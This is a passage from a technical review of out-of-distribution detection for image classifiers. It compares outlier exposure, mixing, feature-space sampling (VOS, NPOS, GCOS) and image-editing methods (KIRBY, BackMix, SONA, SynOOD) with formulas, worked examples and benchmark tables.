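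In many cases the features contained the information needed to detect the outliers, but the score did not use it. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions most useful for a given set of outliers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. However, choosing those directions requires the outliers, and directions chosen for one set do not carry over to others. The 32 directions computed for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it for images of textures and wildlife. A large network may well encode wingtips, but one cannot tell from the ID images that wingtips will be the feature that matters.

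Difficult ID images also make outliers harder to reject. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any single label is appropriate. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, so a threshold that accepts most of the photographs will also accept many outliers.

Li and colleagues conclude that OOD detection using a classifier trained only on ID data is fundamentally flawed. The oracle results justify a narrower claim, that no score can recover a distinction missing from the features. How often the features lack that distinction depends on the network and the outliers.

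### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that under certain conditions the distinction must be missing. Their result uses mutual information, I(a; b), the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero when a and b are independent.

Suppose an image x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task y₁ depends only on x₁. Training compresses the image into a representation z that keeps everything the task needs and minimises

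L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

The first term penalises all information kept about the image, and the second rewards information about the task. Keeping any information about x₂ would raise the first term without improving the second, so the best z has I(x₂; z) = 0. If known and unseen classes differ only in x₂, no score computed from z can distinguish them. The paper's term for this is "label blindness".

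The theorem concerns detectors trained without class labels, for example to predict how far an image is rotated. The experiments testing it held out a quarter of the classes in each of three datasets, which were a facial expression dataset, Stanford Cars and Food-101. On Cars, a detector based on rotation prediction had an AUROC of 51.1%. A detector based on SimCLR, which trains a network to give altered copies of the same image similar features, had an AUROC of 52.5%. MSP from a classifier trained with labels reached 69.2%, so the labels helped. However, its FPR95 was still 88.8%, and label blindness cannot explain that figure because the classifier was trained to predict the labels.

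*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the argument to ordinary classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. Every class shares the look of an X-ray, so that look does not help predict the label, and an ideally compressed representation discards it. The same reasoning applies to the plain wingtips shared by A and B. But the proof measures information over the training images only, so it does not show how a network responds to a wingtip shape absent from those images. Real networks also compress less than the ideal one.

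The experiments show that unrelated images and unseen classes from the same domain pose different problems. For a fine-tuned ResNet-50, averaged over ten of the eleven datasets, MSP had an FPR95 of 61.8% on unseen classes and 38.9% on unrelated images. A nearest-neighbour score on general-purpose features, with no training on the task, had an FPR95 of 79.7% on unseen classes and 0.9% on unrelated images. Filtering out unrelated images with the general-purpose features, then applying a nearest-neighbour score to the classifier's own features for the rest, gave 64.3% and 2.5%. General-purpose features detect nearly all unrelated images, but used alone they are worse than the classifier at detecting unseen classes. This fits the finding of Li, Lu and colleagues that a useful feature can be lost among many irrelevant ones.

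### The gap between similar and dissimilar outliers

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency to confuse new classes with very similar familiar ones at high confidence. Benchmarks can measure this tendency by grading outliers by their similarity to known classes. SSB-hard, from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, consists of about 1,000 ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000 but close to them in meaning. A matching easy set contains more distant categories. Dietterich and Guyer found that max logit had an AUROC of 81.8% on the easy set and 73.2% on the hard one.

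Outlier exposure does not close this gap. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. They used test sets that were similar to the training classes (SSB-hard and NINCO, another set of difficult images) and dissimilar ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 52.6% on the similar sets and 35.2% on the dissimilar ones, compared with 54.8% and 35.4% for MSP without outliers. Training with outliers therefore barely helped on either group.

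The gap is wider on fine-grained datasets. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) compared detectors on Aircraft, Cars, Butterfly and North American Birds. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over three choices of unseen classes, first for unseen classes of the same dataset and then for images from the other three datasets. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features depart from the directions in which training features mainly vary.

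| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Butterfly | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.6 / 28.8 | 43.9 / 12.6 | 67.2 / 11.5 | 77.6 / 31.3 |
| ViM | 92.7 / 0.0 | 82.6 / 0.1 | 77.4 / 2.0 | 91.1 / 15.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 79.9 / 1.2 | 47.5 / 0.1 | 69.0 / 6.6 | 78.6 / 2.0 |

On Aircraft, ViM flags every car, butterfly and bird but accepts almost 93% of the unseen aircraft. Outlier exposure also does very well on images from other datasets, but it is slightly worse than MSP at detecting unseen classes on all four datasets. It trains the network on web images from which the experimenters have removed aircraft. This evidently teaches the network to recognise things that are not aircraft, which helps little in detecting an unfamiliar aircraft.

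### MixOE: blending known images with outliers

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), from Zhang and colleagues, fills in the space between known images and unrelated ones. It blends a training image x_in with an outlier x_out and softens the label to match:

x̃ = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out

ỹ = λ y_in + (1 − λ) U

Here y_in assigns probability 1 to the correct class, and U is again the uniform distribution. The proportion λ is drawn at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when α = 1. With 90 classes and λ = 0.7, the target is about 70.3% for the correct class and 0.3% for each of the others. The loss is

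CE(f(x_in), y_in) + β · CE(f(x̃), ỹ)

where CE is cross-entropy and f(x) stands for the logits. One version averages the pixels as above, and another pastes a patch of one image into the other.

Ordinary outlier exposure trains the classifier to have low confidence only on complete outliers. MixOE also trains it to lower its confidence gradually as an image loses class features. In the ten-feature example, that would widen the difference in confidence between an image with ten features and one with nine. MixOE does not teach the network a feature it lacks, because neither the aircraft photographs nor the web images contain an aircraft with unfamiliar wingtips.

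In the comparison by Li, Huang and Guan, the patch version's FPR95 on unseen classes was 70.6% for Aircraft, 31.1% for Cars, 59.8% for Butterfly and 73.3% for Birds. It did better than both MSP and ordinary outlier exposure on every dataset, by the widest margin on Cars, but it still accepted more than two-thirds of the unseen aircraft and birds.

The advantage does not extend to broader classes. In Wan and colleagues' tests with 200 ImageNet classes, MixOE had an FPR95 of 58.0% on similar outliers, worse than plain MSP's 54.8%. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 51.5%, compared with 19.8% for ordinary outlier exposure.

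### Mixing the logits

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend the network's outputs for the two images:

f̃ = λ f(x_in) + (1 − λ) f(x_out)

The loss is the same as MixOE's, except that the second term uses f̃, the blend of the two images' separate logits, instead of f(x̃), the logits of the blended image. An added consistency term, ‖f̃ − f(x̃)‖₂, penalizes differences between the two, which discourages sudden jumps in confidence between a known image and an outlier.

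They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on Birds, Aircraft or Butterfly for 90 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned it for 10 more with outliers from WebVision. The table gives FPR95 in percent at α = 1.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.50 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| MixOE with consistency term | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Logit mixing | 12.75 | 5.90 | 3.52 |
| Logit mixing with consistency term | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 |

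Logit mixing alone is worse than MixOE on all three datasets. The improvement comes from the consistency term, which also helps ordinary MixOE on two of them. But the term can reduce accuracy on known classes. On Birds, accuracy was 84.9% for MixOE, 79.6% for MixOE with the consistency term and 81.5% for logit mixing with the term.

These error rates are hard to reconcile with the other results. Shinohara and colleagues report an FPR95 of 1.22% for MixOE on Aircraft, with test outliers they describe as held-out classes from the same datasets. Li, Huang and Guan found 70.6% for held-out classes. Their figure for images from other datasets, 0.8%, is much closer to 1.22%. Different training settings are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the two tests may have used different kinds of outliers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the results are weak evidence that logit mixing detects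 unseen aircraft.

### DFDNet: separating class features from style and background

DFDNet, the network that Li, Huang and Guan propose, changes the features themselves. Its first module tries to suppress style, such as colour and lighting. It combines two ways of rescaling the network's internal features:

f_norm = γ f_bn + (1 − γ) f_in

Batch normalisation (f_bn) uses averages over a batch of images and tends to preserve differences between classes. Instance normalisation (f_in) uses each image's own averages, which removes much of the image's style but can also remove class differences. The network learns the balance γ between the two. A Fourier transform then splits the result into amplitude, which mostly reflects style, and phase, which mostly reflects content. A second learned parameter controls how much of the amplitude remains.

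The second module targets the background. It reconstructs the input image from the features and uses a class activation map, which shows the regions that contributed most to the classification, to create a mask M. The mask is 1 where the map exceeds 0.7 and 0 elsewhere. Two losses treat the regions in opposite ways:

L_rec = ‖M · (x − x_rec)‖₂

L_adv = 1 − ‖(1 − M) · (x − x_rec)‖₂

Minimising L_rec makes the reconstruction x_rec accurate inside the mask, while minimising L_adv makes it inaccurate outside the mask, which should leave less information about the background in the features. The total loss is L_cls + L_rec + L_adv, where L_cls is the usual classification loss.

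DFDNet needs no outside images, but its gains without them are small and inconsistent. With MSP as the score, DFDNet lowered FPR95 on unseen classes from 78.6% to 75.3% on Aircraft and from 77.6% to 74.7% on Birds, but raised it from 43.9% to 45.8% on Cars and from 67.2% to 69.0% on Butterfly. Adding DFDNet to the patch version of MixOE improved results on all four datasets, by 1.2 to 4.1 points.

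On images from other datasets, DFDNet alone did better than MSP everywhere, by 12.7 points on Birds. When Li, Huang and Guan added the components one at a time on Birds, simply combining the two normalisations lowered FPR95 on unseen species to 74.5%, slightly better than the full network. Learning the balance γ and adding the Fourier step raised it to 75.8%, and the reconstruction module lowered it to 74.7%. All three steps improved detection of images from other datasets.

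The mask may limit how much the reconstruction module helps with unseen classes. It comes from the classifier, so it marks the regions the classifier already uses. If wingtips do not help separate the known variants, they will probably fall outside the mask, and L_adv will then train the network to discard them along with the sky.

### When suitable outside images are lacking

MixOE and logit mixing require outliers, but having some does not ensure that a network will reject every unseen class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

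The results of Wan and colleagues also support this. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and outliers from Tiny ImageNet, outlier exposure reduced FPR95 from 54.8% to 30.7% on similar test sets. One of those two test sets also came from Tiny ImageNet, but shared no classes with the training outliers. On dissimilar test sets, FPR95 fell only from 58.7% to 54.8%. Similar outliers are usually harder to detect, but here they were easier, probably because the training outliers looked more like them than like the dissimilar ones.

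For an aircraft classifier, the most useful outliers would be photographs of other aircraft, but a user may not have them, particularly if the unseen variant does not exist yet. Photographs of related classes can help, as they did when Dietterich and Guyer added 80 classes from CIFAR-100, but someone has to collect and label them.

Unsuitable outliers can also do harm. Li, Lu and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on noisy or otherwise altered images of its known classes, which it should still label correctly. A user with only aircraft photographs would need another source of outliers that still look mostly like aircraft, and the obvious one to try first is the training photographs.

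## Virtual outliers sampled in the classifier's feature space

Outliers made from training data can be feature vectors instead of images. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, but a ResNet-18 reduces it to a feature vector of 512 numbers before the final layer. The distribution of these vectors is much easier to model than that of images. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore samples artificial feature vectors from the sparse region around each known class and trains the network to tell them from real ones.

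### How VOS samples outliers

Like the Mahalanobis score, VOS models the features of each class k as a Gaussian, with its own mean μ_k and a covariance Σ that all classes share. Once ordinary training has begun to separate the classes, every training step does the following:

1. Add the features of the current images to a queue for each class, and drop the oldest ones.
2. Set μ_k to the average of the features in queue k, and Σ to the average of (h − μ_y)(h − μ_y)ᵀ over all queued features h, where y is the class of h.
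3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
4. Pass the outliers through the final layer to get their logits and energies.
5. Update the network to classify the real images correctly and to separate their energies from those of the outliers.

Formally, a vector v drawn from N(μ_k, Σ) counts as an outlier if its probability density is below a small threshold ε:

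(2π)^(−m/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp( −½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k) ) < ε

Here m is the number of features. Useful values of ε are too small to set by hand, so Du and colleagues rank the draws instead.

Suppose m = 2 and the waterbird queue holds (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, −2) and (4, 2). Its mean is (4, 0). If the landbird queue is the mirror image, with mean (−4, 0), the shared covariance has variances 0.5 and 2 and no correlation. The squared distance of a vector v from the waterbird mean, relative to the spread, is then

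d² = 2(v₁ − 4)² + v₂²/2

Three draws at (4.5, 1), (5, −2) and (3, 4) have d² of 1, 4 and 10, and densities of 0.097, 0.022 and 0.001. VOS would keep (3, 4).

With 10,000 draws instead of three, the least likely draw typically has a d of about 4.4, three times that of an ordinary waterbird. This ratio is much smaller in high dimensions. If the 512 features were Gaussian, nearly all draws would lie about 22.6 units from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 would lie only about 12% farther out. VOS outliers therefore lie close to the edge of a class.

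### The energy loss

The outliers enter training through a second loss term. Writing E for the energy and σ( ) for the logistic function, it is

L_unc = −E_v[ log σ(φ(E(v))) ] − E_x[ log σ(−φ(E(x))) ]

where the first average is over virtual outliers v and the second over training images x. The function φ is a small neural network that turns an energy into a log-odds of being an outlier. The total loss is L_cls + β · L_unc, with β = 0.1 in the main experiments. At test time, the score is σ(−φ(E(x))), the estimated probability that x is in-distribution.

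In the example, let the logits for waterbird and landbird be v₁ and −v₁. The classifier labels the outlier (3, 4) a waterbird with 99.8% confidence. The outlier's energy is −3, compared with −4 for the waterbird mean. If φ(E) = E + 3.5, the loss for these two points is 0.95. If training moved the outlier's energy to −1 and the mean's to −6, the loss would fall to 0.16.

However, the outliers at (4, 6) and (4, −6) are harder to separate from the waterbird mean, which is their midpoint. All three points have the same energy because the logits do not depend on v₂. Changing the final layer cannot fix this. Because −E is a convex function of the features, at least one of the two outliers will always have a value of −E as high as the mean's or higher. The network must either move the real features or use φ to accept only a band of energies.

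Results also depend on when the uncertainty loss is added during training. Du and colleagues tested an object detector, which locates objects as well as classifying them, and used noisy copies of known images as outliers. Adding the loss after 2,000 of 18,000 training steps gave an FPR95 of 60.01%, against 49.55% after 10,000 steps. They explain that early features do not yet separate the classes well enough for the Gaussians to be useful. Keeping ten outliers per class instead of one also worsened FPR95, from 54.69% to 76.25%.

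On conventional OOD, VOS improved on the plain energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it reduced average FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87% on one network and from 27.44% to 22.47% on another. In an object-detection test, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.69% without outliers, 85.98% with pure Gaussian noise as outliers, 88.70% with VOS and 90.18% with real outlier images. Noise alone achieved almost half of VOS's improvement, so part of such a gain may not depend on where the outliers lie.

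### NPOS: dropping the Gaussian assumption

A Gaussian is densest at its centre. If the features of a class formed a ring, the fitted Gaussian would be densest in the empty middle, and VOS would never keep an outlier there. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS), avoid assuming any shape. They measure how isolated a feature vector z is by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour z_(k) among the training features Z:

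d_k(z, Z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖₂

NPOS first scales all features to length 1. In each class, it selects the 200 or 300 training features with the largest d_k as boundary points. It then draws several candidates around each boundary point from a Gaussian with the same small variance in every direction, and keeps the candidate with the largest d_k.

For example, suppose k = 2 and, ignoring the scaling, the training features are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1). The distance to the second-nearest training feature, d₂, is 1 for each of the first four and 2.24 for (3, 1), so (3, 1) is the boundary point. Suppose two candidates are sampled near it: (2.5, 1), with d₂ = 1.5, and (3.4, 1.3), with d₂ = 2.42. NPOS keeps the second, which lies on the far side of the boundary point from the other features. Because NPOS only compares candidates with each other, it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance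 from the training features. *OVOR* (2024), which uses virtual outliers for classifiers that learn new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce "outliers" that lie among the training samples.

The loss that separates outliers from training images is

R_open = −E_v[ log σ(−φ(v)) ] − E_x[ log σ(φ(h(x))) ]

Here φ takes the whole feature vector h(x) as input, so it can draw a boundary all the way around a class, which is difficult with energy alone. NPOS also replaces the usual classification loss. Each class has a prototype vector, such as a running average of its images' features, and the class's logit is the cosine similarity between an image's features and that prototype. Training on these logits pulls the features of images in the same class into a tight cluster.

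The test-time score is the largest softmax probability computed from the cosine similarities. It does not use φ, so the outliers can affect detection only by changing the features the network learns.

Tao and colleagues report that, for networks trained from scratch, NPOS lowered average FPR95 on conventional OOD from VOS's 27.88% to 10.16% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and from 68.18% to 40.77% with CIFAR-100. On the Places365 scene photographs, though, NPOS was much worse than VOS for CIFAR-100, at 80.41% against 29.95%. Part of the gain comes from the new classification loss. On ImageNet-100, replacing that loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised NPOS's FPR95 from 5.76% to 17.94%.

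### Two gaps that feature sampling leaves

Both methods define an outlier by its distance from the training features. This probably leads to two weaknesses, though neither paper tests for them.

The first concerns spurious OOD. Suppose the network in the two-dimensional example relies heavily on water, so that an empty lake has the features (3.5, 0.5). Its d² from the waterbird mean is 0.6, compared with an average of 2 for waterbirds, so it lies deep inside the waterbird cluster. VOS outliers lie far outside that cluster, so training on them does not teach the network to reject the lake. It may even make the lake harder to reject, because the second term of L_unc lowers the energy of the real waterbirds around it. Sampling is more likely to help if the features separate empty scenes from birds, as the general-purpose features tested by Zohrabi and colleagues evidently did.

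The second weakness is that sampling cannot add details missing from the features, such as the unseen airliner's upturned wingtips. A sampled vector is a new combination of existing features and has no pixels from which the network could learn about wingtips. The uncertainty loss does change the earlier layers, but only through the training photographs, in which all wingtips are plain.

### Results on Waterbirds, CelebA, Car and Aircraft

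Regmi's *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* compares both methods on the hard benchmarks. The table gives FPR95 (%) for spurious OOD on Waterbirds and CelebA and fine-grained OOD on Car and Aircraft. CIDER is a useful control because it also pulls each class towards a prototype but uses no outliers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Car | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.41 ± 1.52 | 56.00 ± 2.73 | 58.17 ± 0.99 | 63.79 ± 5.71 |
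| Energy | 59.17 ± 1.43 | 55.19 ± 3.10 | 59.36 ± 2.64 | 51.22 ± 3.88 |
| VOS | 57.66 ± 3.13 | 54.67 ± 2.02 | 63.16 ± 2.77 | 57.31 ± 1.34 |
| NPOS | 42.88 ± 5.95 | 54.35 ± 5.25 | 89.09 ± 0.53 | 68.71 ± 10.57 |
| CIDER | 49.34 ± 17.95 | 50.38 ± 4.98 | 88.95 ± 1.07 | 88.99 ± 1.88 |

The energy score is the fairest baseline for VOS, since VOS trains the network to separate energies. VOS is 1.5 points better on Waterbirds and 0.5 points better on CelebA, but both differences are within the spread between runs. On Car and Aircraft it is 4 to 6 points worse. One would expect this if its outliers lie in the wrong place, but error rates alone cannot confirm that this is the reason.

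On Waterbirds, NPOS lowers FPR95 by 17.5 points compared with MSP and raises AUROC from 77.18% to 89.01%. Its virtual outliers may account for little of this improvement, since CIDER reached an FPR95 of 49.34% without virtual outliers, although CIDER's results varied so much that the comparison is weak. On CelebA, NPOS is no better than MSP given the spread in results.

On Car, NPOS accepts 89.09% of the unseen models and has an AUROC of 55.95%, not far above chance. CIDER's results are almost identical, which suggests that the tight clustering causes the problem, not the outliers. Pulling all photographs of one car model together may remove details that would reveal an unseen model. Unsuitable training settings are another possible cause. Regmi used batches of 32 images on the fine-grained datasets, whereas Tao and colleagues used 256 or 512. Fine-grained datasets also have far fewer photographs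 per class than the 600 to 1,000 features that NPOS keeps in each queue. On Aircraft, NPOS did about 20 points better than CIDER, so the outliers may have helped there.

### Later methods

Most successors change where the outliers lie. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), start from each class mean and move along directions in which the training features barely vary:

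v = μ_k + α u

where u is such a direction. They choose α so that the outlier's Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles for a held-out set of known images. This prevents outliers from being trivially easy or impossible to distinguish from real features. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the range would be 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 4.4 for VOS.

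Their tests show how much the success of VOS depends on the dataset. The table gives FPR95 in percent, always computed with the energy score. Dogs has ten known breeds and five similar unseen ones. MVTec has intact industrial objects as ID and defective ones as OOD. In Retinopathy, the OOD images are retinal images showing eye diseases absent from training.

| Training | Dogs | MVTec | Retinopathy |
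|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 80.00 | 27.69 | 81.50 |
| VOS | 5.00 | 70.77 | 80.00 |
| GCOS | 0.00 | 23.08 | 73.00 |

VOS nearly eliminates the error on Dogs but more than doubles it on MVTec. GCOS beats ordinary training on every dataset, though it still accepts 73% of the images of unfamiliar eye diseases as ID. The Dogs results are uncertain because the test set has only 100 ID images, so five of them determine the threshold. The Dogs error rates in the table are also all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used only about 20 outliers and that VOS and GCOS could differ by a single image.

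Karzanov and Detyniecki also tested coloured digits, where GCOS had an FPR95 of 1.0%, compared with 18.5% for VOS. The outliers in that test are known digits in new colours, so they contain the class feature but not the familiar environmental one. This is the reverse of spurious OOD, so the test doesn't measure how well either method detects images such as empty lakes.

Other methods change the sampling distribution. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) generates outliers sequentially in a chain. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), this method places features on a sphere and guides the chain with nearest-neighbour distances. *VMF-GOS* (2026) also uses a sphere, but replaces the Gaussian with the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes how directions cluster around a mean direction. It samples from a ring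 of low likelihood around each class and generates as many outliers for rare classes as for common ones. Neither change addresses outliers that share their features with a known class.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closer to the problem of familiar backgrounds by taking outlier features from the training images themselves. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each position in an image before averaging them. Ye and colleagues apply the final layer to each position separately and treat a position j as background if

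p_j(y | x) < δ

where y is the image's correct label and δ is 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the dataset. They then fine-tune the network to shrink background vectors whose length exceeds a margin μ, using the loss

L_LF = average over background positions of max(‖z_j‖₂ − μ, 0)

Short vectors tend to produce small logits, so a scene made of such backgrounds should get a low energy-based score. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the method had an average FPR95 of 34.82%, compared with 45.84% for NPOS and 80.53% for VOS. It also did well on photographs of natural scenes, which often share backgrounds with the training images.

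Ye and colleagues did not test the method on Waterbirds, where its selection rule could miss the most harmful backgrounds. If the classifier has learned to associate water with waterbirds, it will give a patch of water in a waterbird photograph a high probability for "waterbird". The patch will then fail the test p_j < δ and not count as background. Only the few photographs of landbirds on water would reliably supply water patches for the loss.

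## Outlier images made by removing or replacing the object

Removing the duck from a photograph of a duck on a lake leaves a spurious OOD image of the kind that misleads a bird classifier. In the notation x = τ(z_inv, z_e), the edit removes z_inv and keeps z_e. Training the classifier to be uncertain about the edited image should teach it not to treat water as evidence for "waterbird".

A linear classifier illustrates this. Suppose the log-odds of "waterbird" are a·s + v·b, where s describes the bird's shape and b the background. In an empty scene, s is 0. If the target is 50% for each class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to v is (σ(v·b) − ½)b. This has the same sign as v, so training on empty scenes moves v towards zero. The gradient with respect to a is (σ(v·b) − ½)s, which is zero because s is 0, so the weight on the bird's shape does not change.

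Methods based on this principle differ in how they find the object, what they put in its place and how they train on the resulting images.

### Erasing the object and filling the gap

KIRBY, from Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fills the gap with the object's surroundings. Kim and colleagues first observed that a network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled pictures of the sea "ship" with about 60% confidence and pictures of mountains "airplane" with about 40%. KIRBY turns each training image into an outlier in three steps:

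1. Compute a class activation map A for the image with a trained classifier, scaled from 0 to 1.
2. Erase every pixel where A is at least λ, usually 0.3.
3. Fill the gap by inpainting, which here means extending the colours at its edge inwards.

A small "rejection network" is then trained to distinguish the training images from the outliers, using the classifier's internal features as input and cross-entropy as the loss. One version has two outputs (ID and OOD), and another adds an OOD class to the known ones. Inpainting takes only about 2 milliseconds for a CIFAR image and 9 for a larger image from STL-10, a ten-class dataset, and the rejection network trains in only five epochs.

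The classifier stays frozen, which preserves its accuracy but also means that it does not learn to ignore water. If it produces the same features for an empty lake as for a lake with a duck, the rejection network cannot separate the two.

On average across six test sets, the two-output version lowered FPR95 from MSP's 48.9% to 9.4% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and from 79.8% to 26.7% with CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 93.1%, compared with 84.6% for outlier exposure, which used a much larger set of real images. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure was slightly better.

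All six of KIRBY's test sets are conventional OOD datasets. The scene photographs of Places365 are the closest to empty backgrounds, and KIRBY did worst on them with both CIFAR datasets. With CIFAR-100, it accepted 72.7% of the scenes as in-distribution, compared with 85.2% for MSP.

### Changing the background and keeping the label

*BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) also trains the classifier not to rely on the background, but without an outlier label. It pastes background from one training image onto another and keeps the second image's label. A duck image keeps its label when a patch of forest is pasted onto it, so the forest stops being evidence for "landbird".

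The mixed image is

x̃ = M ⊙ (1 − C_B) ⊙ x_B + (1 − M) ⊙ x_T

where x_T is the target image, x_B supplies the background and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is 1 inside a randomly placed square that covers a quarter of the image. C_B marks the object in x_B, taken as the 25% of pixels with the highest class activation, and blacks it out before pasting. Because early activation maps are unreliable, BackMix uses a running average of each image's maps. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and the method adds nothing to the cost of classifying an image later.

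It may seem odd that this should help with images that contain no known object. Wang and colleagues explain it by the averaging step near the end of a convolutional network, which gives

z = λ z_f + (1 − λ) z_b

Here z_f and z_b are the average features of the object and the background, and λ is the object's share of the image. If the background varies independently of the label, z_b only adds noise to the classification. The network can remove this noise by making z_b zero or by encoding the background in directions the object does not use. If z_b is zero, a scene with no object has weak features, so its logits are small.

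They tested this idea by attaching an unrelated picture to the bottom of every CIFAR-10 training image without changing the label. On a set of scene images, AUROC rose from 89.5% to 98.7%, about the same as the 98.4% from outlier exposure with the same pictures. The network had learned to ignore unfamiliar content without any loss term for uncertainty.

BackMix gave very uneven gains. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unseen, it raised MSP's AUROC from 67.7% to 91.3%. The 67.7% baseline is surprisingly low, since Dietterich and Guyer reached 88.3% on a similar split with max logit. When Wang and colleagues added BackMix to ARPL, a stronger method, AUROC rose only from 89.8% to 91.0%. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet with ten known classes, it rose from 89.9% to 91.3%, and simply cutting out a square gave 90.4%. These experiments include unseen classes from the same collection, but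 no empty scenes like those in Waterbirds and no fine-grained datasets.

Ye and colleagues' method uses local background features and needs no image editing, because its loss directly shrinks the feature vectors at background positions. It requires a short round of fine-tuning, ten epochs for 100 ImageNet classes. On those classes, its average FPR95 was 31.8%, compared with 36.1% for NPOS and 33.5% for TagFog, which trains on generated images. It compared poorly on textures, with an FPR95 of 30.0% against 8.0% for the best competing method. Ye and colleagues attribute this to textures having features unlike those of natural images, which makes the backgrounds of ordinary photographs poor examples of them. Another limitation is that their benchmarks were conventional.

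### Generating a different object

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. It can put a new object where the original was, whereas KIRBY leaves a smooth patch.

Dream-OOD, introduced in *Dream the Impossible* (2023), generates outlier images from noise instead of editing photographs, so it doesn't need to locate an object. It learns a feature space shared by images and class names, samples points of low likelihood for each class, much as VOS does, and uses Stable Diffusion to turn them into images. It generated 1,000 outliers for each of 100 ImageNet classes and used them to train the classifier with an energy-based uncertainty loss. FPR95 on Places was 39.9%, nearly 20 points lower than with NPOS. This is a conventional test. Spurious OOD requires outliers that keep the training backgrounds, and Dream-OOD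 has no step to preserve them.

SONA, from Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from a training image instead. It adds a random amount of noise to a compressed version of the image, then removes the noise while steering the result towards another class. To find the object, it compares the noise that the diffusion model predicts with and without a prompt c:

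ψ(c) = ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t)

For a photograph of a barn and the prompt "barn", ψ is large where the barn is and small elsewhere. The mask M_S marks the positions with the largest absolute values of ψ, and M_N marks those with the smallest. If the new class is "airliner", SONA steers each step by

Δ = −M_S(barn) ψ(barn) + M_N(barn) ψ(barn) + M_S(airliner) (1 − M_N(barn)) ψ(airliner)

The first term removes the barn, the second preserves the surroundings, and the third adds an airliner while leaving the protected surroundings alone.

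SONA makes one outlier per training image, so a dataset the size of ImageNet-200 requires hundreds of thousands of diffusion model runs. The classifier then trains with outlier exposure and an extra loss term that penalises mutual information between the features of each outlier and those of its source image. Since the two images share mainly their background, this term should discourage the features from encoding the background.

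The table gives AUROC in percent on the similar and dissimilar test sets that Wan and colleagues used, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data.

| Method | Similar outliers | Dissimilar outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| VOS | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.62 | 92.29 |
| SONA | 88.38 | 95.87 |

Dream-OOD does better than MSP on dissimilar outliers but worse on similar ones. SONA does better on both, and its ablation suggests that this is largely because it keeps the surroundings. Without the second term of Δ, its AUROC on similar outliers was 84.6%, barely better than MSP's. Yoon and colleagues also report results on fine-grained benchmarks in an appendix, but their main experiments include no spurious OOD.

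SynOOD, introduced in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the main object with content drawn from the photograph's own context. A model that can describe images lists everything in the picture except the main object, such as the bamboo, leaves and railing around a panda. These words become the prompt for an inpainting diffusion model, which partly redraws the whole image without a mask. SynOOD then uses the gradient of an energy-based loss to adjust the initial noise over three rounds, to try to place the result near the boundary between ID and OOD.

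Li, Jiang and colleagues use 50,000 such outliers to fine-tune CLIP, a pre-trained network that matches images with text. CLIP compares each test image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of "negative labels", words for other things. They train an extra layer on the image side and adjust about half of the negative labels so that the outliers match them better. The extra layer adds under 2 milliseconds per test image.

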